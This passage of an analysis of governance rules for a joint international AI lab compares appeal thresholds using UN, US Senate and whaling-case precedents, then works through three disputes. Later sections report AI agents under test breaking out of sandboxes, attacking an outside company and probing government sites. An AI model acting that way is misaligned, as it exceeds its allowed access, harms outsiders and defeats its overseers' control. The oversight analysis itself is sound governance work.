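A joint lab can use both defaults. For a small training run whose outputs only named staff can use, the team's classification could stand if the experts did not rule within 15 days. The register office would first have to accept the entry as complete, and the technical body would need the power to reopen the case if new facts emerged. The FDA's version is too rigid about reopening cases, because a lab may learn that a model is dangerous in ways that no public health exception would cover.

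Anything that gives outsiders access to a model should stay under the stricter default, however late the ruling is. The right default for use by the lab's own engineers is less clear. Engineers may lose weeks of work if they have to stop using a coding model during a dispute, and no outsider can copy the model in the meantime. But if the model can automate AI research, the lab may not be able to undo what it learns from a few weeks of use, and there may be no later vote before that happens. Until the council has estimated M for this kind of use, the stricter default is safer, with a fast ruling to keep D small.

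## Appeal to the council

Under the design described so far, the technical body's ruling is binding unless a large majority of the council overturns it. The charter must specify the size of that majority, who may appeal, by when, on what evidence, and which members hear the appeal. The size of the majority matters most, because setting it wrongly nullifies the deployment threshold.

### The majority that decides the class

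Suppose the experts rule that the trial with the forty doctors is a deployment, and A, B and D appeal. If 51 votes are enough to change the classification, these three members can use their 59 votes to declare the trial an ordinary matter and then approve it. Any of the 131 combinations of members that can win an ordinary decision but not a deployment vote could do the same.

If reclassifying the trial takes 67 votes, A, B and D need to persuade another member, such as C, who might agree that the trial is research and still vote against reclassifying it. Such an appeal usually succeeds only if it convinces a member who does not want the result.

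The drawback is that any group of members with 34 votes can keep an activity in the stricter class, however weak their reasons. They could also halt the work, but a halt lapses after 60 days unless 51 votes extend it, whereas a classification has no end date.

### China's seat in the General Assembly

Article 18 of the United Nations Charter lists "important questions" that need two thirds of the members present and voting, including the admission and expulsion of members. Under paragraph 3, all other questions need only a simple majority, including "the determination of additional categories" of two-thirds questions, so a simple majority can make later decisions harder to pass.

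Until 1971 the government in Taipei held China's UN seat. Supporters of the People's Republic repeatedly proposed to seat Beijing's representatives and expel Taipei's. From 1961, the United States and its allies answered with a resolution declaring any change in China's representation an important question, which required a two-thirds majority. For years the requirement made no difference, because Beijing's supporters didn't have even a simple majority. In 1969 they lost by 48 votes to 56, according to Tanner's *U.N. vote on China ‘start of trend’*. In 1970 they won a majority, but the proposal failed because they didn't have two-thirds.

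| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970: require two thirds | 66 | 52 | 7 | Adopted |
| 1970: seat Beijing, expel Taipei | 51 | 49 | 25 | Failed, needing 67 of the 100 votes cast |
| 1971: require two thirds | 55 | 59 | 15 | Rejected |
| 1971: seat Beijing, expel Taipei | 76 | 35 | 17 | Adopted |

Most governments backed the voting threshold that suited the result they wanted. The roll calls in the United Nations' *1913th Plenary Meeting* (1970) show that 47 of the 51 states that voted to seat Beijing also voted against the two-thirds requirement. Of the 49 that voted against seating it, 46 voted for the requirement and three abstained.

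Only Austria, Canada, Italy and the United Kingdom supported both resolutions. Italy had just recognised Beijing and wanted it seated. But its delegate argued that deciding which government represents a state was important enough to need the agreement of a significant number of members. He added that it was hard to imagine the majority's will being ignored for long, and offered to reconsider the procedure the next year.

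British officials were less high-minded about the rule their government had voted for. Four days after the vote, a colleague of Morgan's called it a "blocking device" in a note held in the same Foreign Office file as Morgan's *American Attitudes towards Chinese Representation in the United Nations* (1970). The colleague also considered whether Beijing's supporters might turn to other UN bodies that control their own membership, where the rule probably would not apply. A joint lab's charter should prevent a similar move by making an activity's class binding on every part of the lab, so that a majority that loses on appeal can't get the same trial approved by a budget committee.

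The 16 states that voted for the requirement and then abstained on the seat decided the outcome. Without their votes, the requirement would have failed by 50 to 52. The four states that supported both resolutions were not decisive, since the requirement would still have passed by 62 to 56 if all of them had opposed it. Ireland, one of the 16, had long wanted Beijing in the UN but did not want to expel Taipei, and the resolution on the seat offered both or neither. Colombia and Sierra Leone had the same objection and voted against that resolution. Colombia's delegate said openly that the higher threshold was also a way to avoid an injustice to Taipei.

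Guyana's delegate predicted that a resolution that only seated Beijing would also change the procedural vote. Similarly, if a lab team bundles a harmless test with a risky one in a single register entry, members who object to the risky test will support the stricter class for the whole entry. Before voting on an appeal, the council should let the team split the entry.

### How the threshold fell

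In 1971 the sponsors narrowed the requirement to proposals that would deprive Taipei of representation. The United Nations' *Political and security questions* records that the Assembly agreed, 61 to 53, to vote on the requirement first, and then rejected it 59 to 55. UPI's *Red China gains U.N. position* (1971) attributed the American defeat to the 15 states that abstained, including Italy, the Netherlands, Laos and Turkey. All four had voted for the requirement a year earlier. The requirement would have passed if five of the 15 had voted for it.

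On the votes cast, a two-thirds requirement would not have saved Taipei's seat, since the final resolution got 76 of 111 votes and would have needed 74. But the earlier defeat of that requirement may have helped the resolution. Tunisia announced afterwards that it would vote in favour, and Taipei's delegation withdrew before the final vote.

The 1971 vote also exposed a gap in Article 18. The article already required a two-thirds majority to expel a member, and the resolution used the word "expel". Taipei's supporters argued that the two-thirds rule therefore applied. Beijing's supporters replied that China was a member either way and that the Assembly was only choosing who represented it. Article 18 lets a simple majority add to the list of two-thirds questions, but it does not specify who decides whether a proposal is already on the list. By rejecting the two-thirds requirement, a simple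 majority in effect decided that this proposal was not. United Nations lawyers have advised that the Assembly cannot change the majorities the Charter sets, but in 1971 it did not need to, because it could decide which questions required them.

Some delegates thought the requirement had been improper from the start. Ceylon's delegate argued, in a 1970 debate recorded by the United Nations, that the Assembly could add "categories of questions" to the list but not single cases. The distinction is worth adopting in a lab. If A, B and D have to propose that every trial with fewer than fifty outside users is an ordinary matter, they have to accept the same rule for trials they would oppose. The distinction is easy to evade, though, because a single case can be worded as a category, as in "any proposal to change the representation of China".

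### The double veto and the president's ruling

The Security Council began with the opposite rule, which made it very hard to move a matter into the easier class. In a 1945 statement on voting, the four governments sponsoring the San Francisco conference, joined by France, predicted that disputes over whether an important matter was procedural would be unlikely. If one arose, classing the matter as procedural would need seven of the Council's then eleven votes, including those of all five permanent members. This is the origin of the double veto described earlier.

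United Nations records list five votes on such a finding between 1946 and 1950, and a later United Nations supplement adds one from 1959.

| Date | Proposal | For, against and abstaining on "procedural" | President | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1946 | Keep the Spanish question on the Council's list | 8–2–1 | Mexico | Not procedural |
| August 1946 | Postpone two membership applications | 5–4–2 | Poland | Not procedural |
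| September 1947 | Refer Greek border incidents to the General Assembly | 8–2–1 | Soviet Union | Not procedural |
| May 1948 | Set up a sub-committee on Czechoslovakia | 8–2–1 | France | Not procedural |
| September 1950 | Invite the People's Republic of China | 9–1–1 | United Kingdom | Procedural |
| September 1959 | Set up a sub-committee on Laos | 10–1–0 | Italy | Procedural |

At least one permanent member voted against the finding each time. In 1948 and 1959 the Council gave opposite answers to nearly the same question, whether it could set up a sub-committee to gather evidence. Both sides could cite the San Francisco statement. One paragraph treated setting up subsidiary bodies as procedural, while another treated investigations as substantive because they could start a "chain of events" leading to enforcement.

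The difference lay in the president's ruling and in rule 30 of the Council's procedure, under which a challenged ruling stands unless the Council overrules it. In 1948 the French president ruled that the veto had worked. Six members voted to overrule him and two voted to support him, but overruling took seven votes, so his ruling stood. In 1950 the British president ruled that the veto had not worked. When he put the challenge to a vote, no member voted for it, against it or to abstain, so his ruling also stood. In 1959 nobody asked for a vote on the Italian president's ruling.

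Under rule 30, the president decided which side needed seven votes. In the Laos case, this let a majority of ten overrule a single objector, and some permanent members argued that a veto should not defeat a classification that was clear from the Charter. But the presidency rotates monthly, so nobody can rely on the rule for protection. The model clause already stops the lab's chair from deciding an activity's class as a point of order. A lab also needs some way to override a lone objector, and a fixed number of votes does this more predictably than a chair's ruling.

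The General Assembly tried to reduce these arguments by sorting decisions in advance. In 1948 a sub-committee reviewed 98 decisions that the Security Council had taken or might take, according to the United Nations. The following year the Assembly recommended that the Council treat 35 kinds of decision as procedural. Members cited that list in the 1950 debate.

### California's waivers in the US Senate

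The clearest recent case of a majority relabelling a decision to avoid a voting threshold comes from the United States Senate. Most bills there need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, but under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a resolution that cancels a federal agency's "rule" needs only a simple majority.

California can set stricter vehicle-emission standards than the federal government if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver. Under President Biden, the EPA granted waivers for several sets of standards, one of which would end sales of new petrol-only cars in the state by 2035. In February 2025, under President Trump, the EPA sent three waiver decisions to Congress as rules. GAO, Congress's auditor, replied in March that the decisions were not rules under the Congressional Review Act. The Senate's parliamentarian, its non-partisan adviser on procedure, agreed.

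On 21 May the Republican majority voted that the resolutions qualified for the simple-majority procedure anyway. The next day the Senate repealed the waiver for cars by 51 votes to 44, nine short of the 60 it would normally have needed to end debate. The president signed the repeal in June, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

The majority had an argument, since the auditor's opinion was only advice, the EPA itself had submitted the waivers as rules, and standards that shape the national car market look more like rules than like a decision on one applicant. The Senate also makes its own procedure, so a majority willing to change the 60-vote practice can do so openly. A lab's charter can prevent the council from changing its voting thresholds, but it also has to protect the vote on which class an activity belongs to. The General Assembly's thresholds were in a charter too,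 and a simple majority could still decide what they covered.

In both the Senate and the 59-vote trial, the body that wanted the looser procedure made the final decision on whether it applied, and the independent opinion was only advisory. An ally of the majority also chose the label. The same is likely to happen in a lab if its executives share the majority's aims and write the register entries.

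### A different majority in each direction

The best answer to the dilemma is to require 67 votes to move an activity into a looser class than the experts chose, and 51 to move it into a stricter one. Article 18 already works this way on paper, since a simple majority can add to the two-thirds list. The lab's charter would fill the gap that decided the 1971 case by requiring 67 votes to find that something is *not* on the list.

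Binding rulings reduce the 34-vote problem. A minority can't put an activity in the stricter class by itself. Once the short stricter default ends, it can only preserve a class that the experts chose. If the experts chose wrongly, the team can redesign the work or bring new facts. The experts should also review each strict ruling after a year, so that 34 votes can't keep a mistake in place indefinitely.

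The 51-vote rule for tightening matters less when the looser class already needs an ordinary decision, because members with 51 votes against a trial can vote it down. The rule helps when some supporters want a higher threshold, as Italy did, or when the looser class involves no vote at all. If the experts ruled that engineers' use of a model to write training code was routine, C to I, with 52 votes between them, could move it into the deployment class, and A and B, with 48, could not stop them. If tightening also took 67 votes, the ruling would stand unless the same seven members halted the work altogether. Letting 34 votes tighten a class would go too far, because a minority could then permanently class any routine project as a deployment.

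The same rule should protect halts. If 51 votes could reclassify a halt motion as an ordinary decision, A, B and D could defeat any halt.

The World Trade Organization also sets a higher bar for interpreting its rules than for applying them. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, lists it as deciding by majority in general but requiring three quarters for interpretations of members' obligations. A lab should avoid lowering its threshold over time, as Intelsat's interim agreements did. According to the note, important decisions there needed the United States plus other members with 12.5% of the votes, but only 8.5% after 60 days. A falling threshold prevents deadlock, but it does so by rewarding whoever can wait. If the required 67 votes fell to 51 after two months, A, B and D would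 wait until then.

### Who may appeal, and when

Any council member should be able to appeal, but the project team should have to find a member willing to appeal for it. This requirement doesn't hurt a good case, because an appeal for a looser class ultimately needs 67 votes, and it can't get them if none of the nine members will sponsor it.

An appeal in the other direction needs more care, since it can prolong a delay. Suppose the experts rule that the trial is not a deployment and member I, with 2 votes, appeals. If every appeal suspended the ruling, member I could add a week to each dispute. The charter could let the ruling take effect during the appeal unless members with a total of 34 votes join it. Those members could halt the work anyway, so the suspension gives them little extra power.

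The experts' draft ruling gives them time to organise. If they join by the day of the final ruling and the council must decide within a week, the dispute stays within the 22-day limit. If the council doesn't decide, the ruling stands. Otherwise, whichever side preferred the suspension could keep it in place by staying away from the meeting.

In an appeal about a deployment, the council should vote on the activity's class before voting on the proposal itself. In 1947 the Security Council's president ruled that members had to classify a proposal before voting on it, so that they would know what majority it needed. The Council overruled him by eight votes to two, and on three of the five early occasions it voted on the proposal first. That order suits a disputed halt motion, but in a deployment appeal every member would know exactly what their vote on the class would do. With 59 votes for the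 trial already on record, members would knowingly be deciding its outcome when they voted on its class.

### What the council may consider

The council should consider only the evidence the experts had, which is the register entry and the computing and access logs, along with their ruling, its reasons and any dissents. A party with new evidence should take it to the experts, who can confirm or change their ruling within a few days. Without this limit, a team might withhold awkward test results from the experts and then present a favourable version to the ambassadors on the council.

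If the experts overlooked a document or never asked for it, a closed record would lead the council to repeat their mistake. Members should be able to send a case back once, by 51 votes, with a list of questions.

### Members with a stake in the result

Suppose the forty doctors work in B, whose health ministry is paying for the trial. Barring B from the appeal seems fair, but its effect depends on whether the threshold changes.

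| Member barred | Votes left | If 67 votes are still needed | If 67% of the remaining votes is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | A, B and D fail with 59 | Same |
| B | 82 | A, C and D fail with 55 | A, C and D succeed, as 55 are needed |
| C | 86 | A, B and D fail with 59 | A, B and D succeed, as 58 are needed |

If the threshold shrinks when a member is barred, A, B and D can win by having C disqualified, perhaps because a company in C sells a competing product. A fixed threshold prevents that by counting a barred member as a vote against the looser class. This gives opponents a reason to accuse supporters of conflicts of interest, but any resulting errors are on the side of caution.

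Deciding which members have a stake can become another dispute about classification. The UN Charter requires a party to a "dispute" before the Security Council to abstain from some votes. In 1946, Syria and Lebanon complained about France and the United Kingdom, which both denied that the matter was a dispute. Delegates noticed that a permanent member might veto the finding that a dispute existed, and so keep its right to vote on the matter. France and the United Kingdom chose to abstain, and the Council never settled the question. The rule caused less trouble in 1960, when the case was clear and Argentina did not vote on its own complaint that Israel had seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann on Argentine territory.

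Every member of a joint lab has paid for it and hopes to gain from its models, so a broad conflict-of-interest test would disqualify all nine. The charter should bar a member from deciding an appeal only if its government runs or directly funds the activity, or is accused of giving false information about it. Experts drawn by lot could decide whether either condition applies.

### How closely to review the ruling

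The council could classify the activity from scratch, overturn only rulings that no reasonable expert could have made, or apply a standard between the two. An international court faced the same choice in a whaling dispute.

The International Whaling Commission suspended commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. But the 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Japan used this exception for a programme in the Southern Ocean called JARPA II, which planned to take about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, where Japan argued that the convention gave it wide discretion to decide what counted as research.

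In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the Court held that whether whaling was for scientific research could not depend simply on the perception of the state issuing the permit. It asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, and declined to judge whether the programme was good science or good policy. It examined whether Japan had seriously considered non-lethal methods, how it had chosen the sample sizes, and whether the catches matched them. By the 2012–13 season the minke catch had fallen to 103, and Japan had taken 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in all, yet it maintained that the research could still meet its aims.

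The Court accepted that JARPA II involved activities that could broadly count as research. But by 12 votes to 4 it found that the permits were not "for purposes of" research, because Japan had not justified the scale of the killing. Judge Owada, dissenting, thought the Court had gone too far in assessing the science.

The method suits a joint lab because teams will often describe a trial as research. The register entry for the forty-doctor trial would have to state a question, such as whether the model reduces prescribing errors. A reviewer could then ask why the trial needs forty doctors, whether a test on invented patients would answer the question, what comparison the team will make, and what will happen to the doctors' access when the trial ends. If the team can't explain the number of doctors, or plans to leave the model in place afterwards, the purpose is probably use rather than research.

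The technical body should apply this test to the team's claim, as the Court applied it to Japan's. The council, by contrast, reviews the work of independent experts with no project to defend, so it should ask only whether they applied the charter's definition and whether the record can support their conclusion. Members may ignore this limit, because a state, unlike a judge, does not have to explain its vote. Requiring each member that votes to overturn a ruling to publish its reasons would help a little, but the 67-vote threshold is the main safeguard.

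After the Court's ruling, Japan ended JARPA II, but in 2015 it began a new research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. It also withdrew its consent to the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about research on marine life, and in 2019 it left the Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. A lab should make the reasons for a ruling apply to any later entry with the same purpose and users. Otherwise a team can rename its trial and start again, although no appeal rule can stop a member from leaving.

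### Appeal rules compared

| Appeal rule | Who gains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 51 votes decide the class | Members with 51 to 66 votes | They relabel a deployment and then approve it |
| 67 votes to overturn any ruling | The experts and those who appointed them | A lenient ruling on routine work stands even if most votes are against it |
| 67 votes to loosen, 51 to tighten | Members with 34 votes, once the experts have chosen the stricter class | A mistaken strict ruling can last until the experts review it |
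| 67 votes to loosen, 34 to tighten | Small minorities | They can turn any routine project into a deployment |
| Any member may veto a ruling, as either country can in part of MIRI's draft | Whichever side lost before the experts | The ruling settles nothing |
| The chair's ruling stands unless the council overrules it | The government holding the chair | Similar cases get opposite answers |
| The threshold falls over time | The side that can afford to wait | 59 votes eventually become enough |
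| An outside court decides | Members with few votes and a strong argument | The whaling case took almost four years, longer than most models stay in use |

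## Three contested activities taken through the procedure

How much the procedure matters depends on the activity and on how the votes divide. Suppose the example council faces three disputes, and each could go through any of four designs.

- With a register alone, the team's class stands once the register office has checked the figures. The office files a member's objection, but nobody has the power to act on it.
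- If the technical body has the final word, the stricter default applies until the experts rule on day 15. If the ruling makes a council vote necessary, the council holds it by day 22.
- If the council decides by simple majority, the stricter default applies until it meets on day 7, when 51 votes settle the class.
- In the combined design, the experts rule on day 15 and their ruling ends the stricter default, unless members holding 34 votes appeal. The council then meets by day 22, and lifting the stricter treatment takes 67 votes.

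None of the three activities has started. Each team has claimed a class that needs no council vote, and every member takes a side. Day 0 is the day a member disputes the class, and the deadlines follow the model clause.

Each dispute resembles something that happened in 2026 at Anthropic or OpenAI, the American companies that make Claude and ChatGPT. The companies themselves or the EU's regulator made the real decisions; there was no joint lab or council vote.

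### Using a new model for capabilities research

The lab has just finished training Model 5. Its engineers want to use it for capabilities research, specifically to design experiments and write code for the stronger Model 6. They classified this in the register as routine work because nobody outside the lab will have access. C disputes that classification. A, B and D, with 59 votes, favour the use, and the other six members, with 41, oppose it.

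Suppose the charter defines a deployment as using a model for tasks whose results people rely on, inside or outside the lab. The experts can then apply the definition without making policy, and they conclude that this activity is a deployment.

With a register alone, the engineers start on day 0. The register office can confirm that only staff are on the access list, but C never disputed that. If the technical body has the final word, the experts rule on day 15. The council votes by day 22, and the use fails because it gets 59 votes and needs 67.

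If a simple majority decides the class, A, B and D declare the use routine on day 7 and the engineers start the same day. In the combined design, the same three members appeal the experts' ruling. They have far more than the 34 votes needed to appeal, but they lose on day 22 because they cannot reach the 67 needed to win.

Anthropic announced a limit on this kind of use on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI development must slow down, though he considers stopping it infeasible and undesirable. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei calls the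 wait an experiment, and said it could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a day shorter than the time the joint lab's experts have to rule. Anthropic's engineers also know from the start that they can use the model once the wait ends, whereas the joint lab's engineers may never get permission. Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop developing such models altogether, objects that the wait gains too little time. He calculates that even if it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the point where people lose control, six waits add up to only 84 days, and he generously assumes that no progress happens during those days.

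Amodei proposes that legislation require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Like the joint lab's technical body, that agency could respond to test results from the new model. Häggström writes that Amodei is unwilling to adopt the longer period without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

Even with a fixed wait, Anthropic's staff must decide whether a model advances the frontier, when its training ended, and whether a piece of research aims to improve capabilities. The last decision is the hardest, because work on how to reward a model for honest answers may also make it more useful. Amodei accepts that using AI to improve AI is "a broad spectrum of activities", from writing code that filters data to building a successor model unaided. He asks for "a principled way to draw a line" between the extremes.

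Anthropic applies its own rule to its own research, much as a team does when there is only a register. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access. They would be well placed to notice if staff described capabilities research as something else.

Some evidence suggests that use inside a lab deserves as much scrutiny as a deployment. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access. But it then used the failures to write new tests, which it could not have done without some internal use. A joint lab that refuses the engineers' whole plan could still let named evaluators try Model 5 on a limited set of tasks.

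The class would change if the engineers asked Model 5 only to repeat finished experiments and nothing it produced went into Model 6. The engineers know which tasks they plan to give it, and the leader of the Model 6 project knows what that project will use, but both have a reason to describe the work as a test. The computing office has more reliable evidence, because its records show whether code written by Model 5 ran in a job for Model 6. Those records exist only after the work begins, so a ruling that the use is routine should require the team to keep the two projects separate and let the experts check that it has.

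### A small training run during a halt

The council has halted "the training of Model 6" for 60 days, of which 20 have passed. Another team wants to train a much smaller model, using 10^23 operations, to compare two training methods. The results might influence how the lab trains Model 6. B, C and H, who hold 36 votes, argue that the halt covers preparation for the Model 6 run as well as the run itself. The experts disagree with them because the motion named only Model 6. The other six members, who hold 64 votes, want the smaller run to go ahead.

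| Design | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Register alone | The office files the objection on day 0 | The run starts on day 0 |
| Technical body final | The run waits; the experts rule on day 15 that the halt does not cover it | The run starts on day 15 |
| Council by simple majority | The run waits; 64 votes against 36 settle the class on day 7 | The run starts on day 7 |
| Combined | The experts rule on day 15, but B, C and H appeal; on day 22 the supporters are three votes short of 67 | The run waits until the halt ends on day 40 |

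The run starts on day 40 because extending the halt would take 51 votes, which B, C and H do not have. B and C have 32 votes between them, too few to appeal without H's 4.

The combined design gives the minority more power here than the rule recommended for appeals, which requires 51 votes to move an activity into a stricter class than the experts chose. Under that rule, B, C and H could delay the run only until the council met on day 22.

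In all four designs, B, C and H also have enough votes to pass a new halt that names small comparison runs. If they pass it on day 15, it lasts until day 75, much longer than anything they could gain from an appeal. They would have to accept the experts' ruling first, because a new halt of the same work within six months takes 51 votes. H might also refuse to stop every small experiment in the lab.

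Anthropic drew a similar line between large and small work when it delayed its next model. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (Amodei's essay, quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the delay and that "we undertook it proactively" (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*). The company will extend the delay if security and safety are not good enough by January.

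Smaller internal research and development continues during the delay, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), a summary of press reports. A small comparison run would therefore probably go ahead at Anthropic, even if its results helped with the delayed model. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to areas such as alignment. A single management can decide on the delay and the staff move together. In a joint lab, the model clause stops a halt motion from moving money or computing power, but it does not mention staff, and a careful drafter would add them.

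OpenAI's pauses show how much the scope of a halt can vary. After its agents attacked an outside company in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning on "our latest models intended for deployment" for two weeks.

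On 18 August the largest planned run was still on hold while "smaller-scale training and evaluations" continued. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved jobs to more secure systems. This resembles the model clause's exception for security and safety tests, but OpenAI required that work to meet the new security standard before it could resume.

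OpenAI paused training a second time on 25 September, after another of its agents got out of a test. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Before doing so, it wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and to test the system for other gaps by attacking it, according to Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

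Descriptions of what stopped differed slightly. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), an article on a French website, reports that the pause covered training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models. Kahn quotes an OpenAI manager who wrote that "all inference" for those models had stopped. Inference means running a trained model for any purpose, so an engineer could ask one a simple question without tools under the narrower description but not under the broader one. In a single company, a manager can clear that up with a message to staff, but in a joint lab, members who want the work to continue would cite the narrower description and their opponents the broader one.

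According to Le Recul, four days after the pause began, OpenAI released a new model that it had classed as critical for cybersecurity. Stopping training does not stop the release of a model that is already trained. The sponsors of a joint lab's halt need not worry much about this, because their 34 votes can also block a deployment. But they need to name every other kind of work they want to stop.

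The small run's class depends on its connection to Model 6. If the team plans to reuse the small model's weights or training data for Model 6, the run is arguably the first stage of Model 6. The Model 6 team would know about such a plan, and the register might show it if both entries list the same data. The computing office would know whether the run was one of twenty similar runs that together made up a substantial part of the halted work.

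The reason for the halt matters too. If B, C and H voted for it because outsiders could reach the lab's computers, a small run on the same computers carries the same risk as a large one. The sponsors could invent a broader reason after the vote, so the experts should rely on the text of the motion and any explanation attached to it at the time. A halt motion could, for example, stop all training on a named group of machines until engineers have fixed their network.

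### Testing agents with access to outside systems

A team wants to find out whether agents based on Model 5 can detect security weaknesses in working websites. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The register entry describes the work as a safety test by staff. E disputes this classification, and the experts rule that the work is a deployment, because the agents can affect people outside the lab who use or own the websites. A, B, C and D, with 73 votes, favour the tests.

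The tests start on day 0 with a register alone, and on day 7 with a simple majority, when the four supporters decide how to classify them. The 73 votes would be enough even if the council classified the tests as a deployment.

If the technical body has the final word, the experts rule on day 15 and the council approves the deployment by day 22. The combined design gives the same result, and the supporters have no reason to appeal. In both designs, the team can save 15 days by asking for a deployment vote without waiting for the ruling. If the council can meet within a week, the tests start on day 7. The five opponents have only 27 votes, so they cannot impose a halt.

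The delay still has some value because the council can use it to set conditions. A member such as D might withhold its 11 votes until the team shows that the websites' owners have agreed. Without D, the supporters have 62 votes, too few to approve the tests. A register alone would not let D set such a condition.

The equivalent dispute in the European Union is about whether tests of this kind fall under the AI Act. During 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached the systems of outside organisations. In September, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts had begun to question how far the EU's powers extend over such incidents. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, later sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and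 Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that it designed a laboratory test and that an agent's unplanned escape did not turn it into a real-world one. The Commission could answer that the agents acted on real systems whose owners had not agreed to take part.

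Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers still contest the Act's reach. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models they never release may still fall under the Act.

The question was still open in early December 2026. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the AI Office could start formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision might slip into January. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

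The AI Office is working out after the fact whether the tests were exempt research, and a request for information does not suspend any testing. A joint lab would classify its tests beforehand. That helps with the planned tests in this case, but less with an agent that escapes from a sealed test. The entry for a sealed test would list the agents as having no outside access, and the experts would be right to call it research. The lab therefore needs a rule that any unplanned outside access cancels the entry and stops the test.

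The model clause has two gaps when applied to agents. It requires the lab to suspend outsiders' access to a model at once but does not mention the model's access to outside systems, so agent tests already in progress could continue for two more days. It also lets safety tests already on the register continue throughout a dispute, and the team has described this activity as a safety test. A lab should suspend a model's access to outside systems immediately and limit the exception for safety tests to those without such access.

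Even an immediate suspension requires a member to notice the problem and file a notice, and an agent can act much faster than that. OpenAI's August rules apply the stricter default more quickly. When its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A joint lab could give its own staff the same duty and let the council's members dispute the activity's class afterwards.

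Agent tests would move into a less strict class if the websites were copies on the lab's own computers. Real websites whose owners had agreed in writing would be harder to classify, since their users would still be outside the lab. The evaluation team knows which addresses it gave the agents, and the security engineers know which others the agents could reach. The website owners know what they agreed to, and because they have their own access records, they may learn before the lab does that an agent has gone further than planned. The technical body should accept evidence directly from the owners.

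### The results compared

The table includes the same disputes with the experts ruling the other way. It also includes a version of the combined design in which overriding a lenient ruling takes 51 votes, as recommended for appeals.

| Design | Research with a new model (59 votes for) | Small run during a halt (64 for) | Agent tests (73 for) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register alone | Starts day 0 | Starts day 0 | Starts day 0 |
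| Technical body final | Refused day 22 | Starts day 15 | Starts day 22, or day 7 with an early vote |
| Technical body final, opposite ruling | Starts day 15 | Waits until day 40 | Starts day 15, or day 7 with an early vote |
| Council by simple majority | Starts day 7 | Starts day 7 | Starts day 7 |
| Combined | Refused day 22 | Waits until day 40 | Starts day 22, or day 7 with an early vote |
| Combined, opposite ruling | Refused day 22 | Waits until day 40 | Starts day 15, or day 7 with an early vote |
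| Combined, with 51 votes to override a lenient ruling | Refused day 22 | Starts day 22 | Starts day 22, or day 7 with an early vote |

In the combined design, reversing the experts' ruling changes only the date the agent tests start, never whether an activity goes ahead during the dispute or the halt. This follows from the thresholds. If the opponents of an activity have at least 34 votes, they can appeal against a lenient ruling, and the supporters have at most 66 votes, too few to win. If the opponents have fewer than 34, the supporters have at least 67 and can win whatever the experts decide.

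The experts' ruling matters only if some members stay neutral. Suppose C opposes using Model 5 for research but does not want to challenge the experts. If the experts classify the use as routine, the other opponents have only 27 votes and cannot appeal, so the engineers can start on day 15. If the experts classify it as a deployment, A, B and D have only 59 votes, so the vote fails.

Requiring 51 votes to override a lenient ruling gives the experts more influence, even when every member takes a side. If they called the research use routine, the 41 votes against it could not override the ruling, and the engineers would start by day 22. The experts would have allowed a use that could not win a deployment vote, so their mistakes would matter more than in the original combined design.
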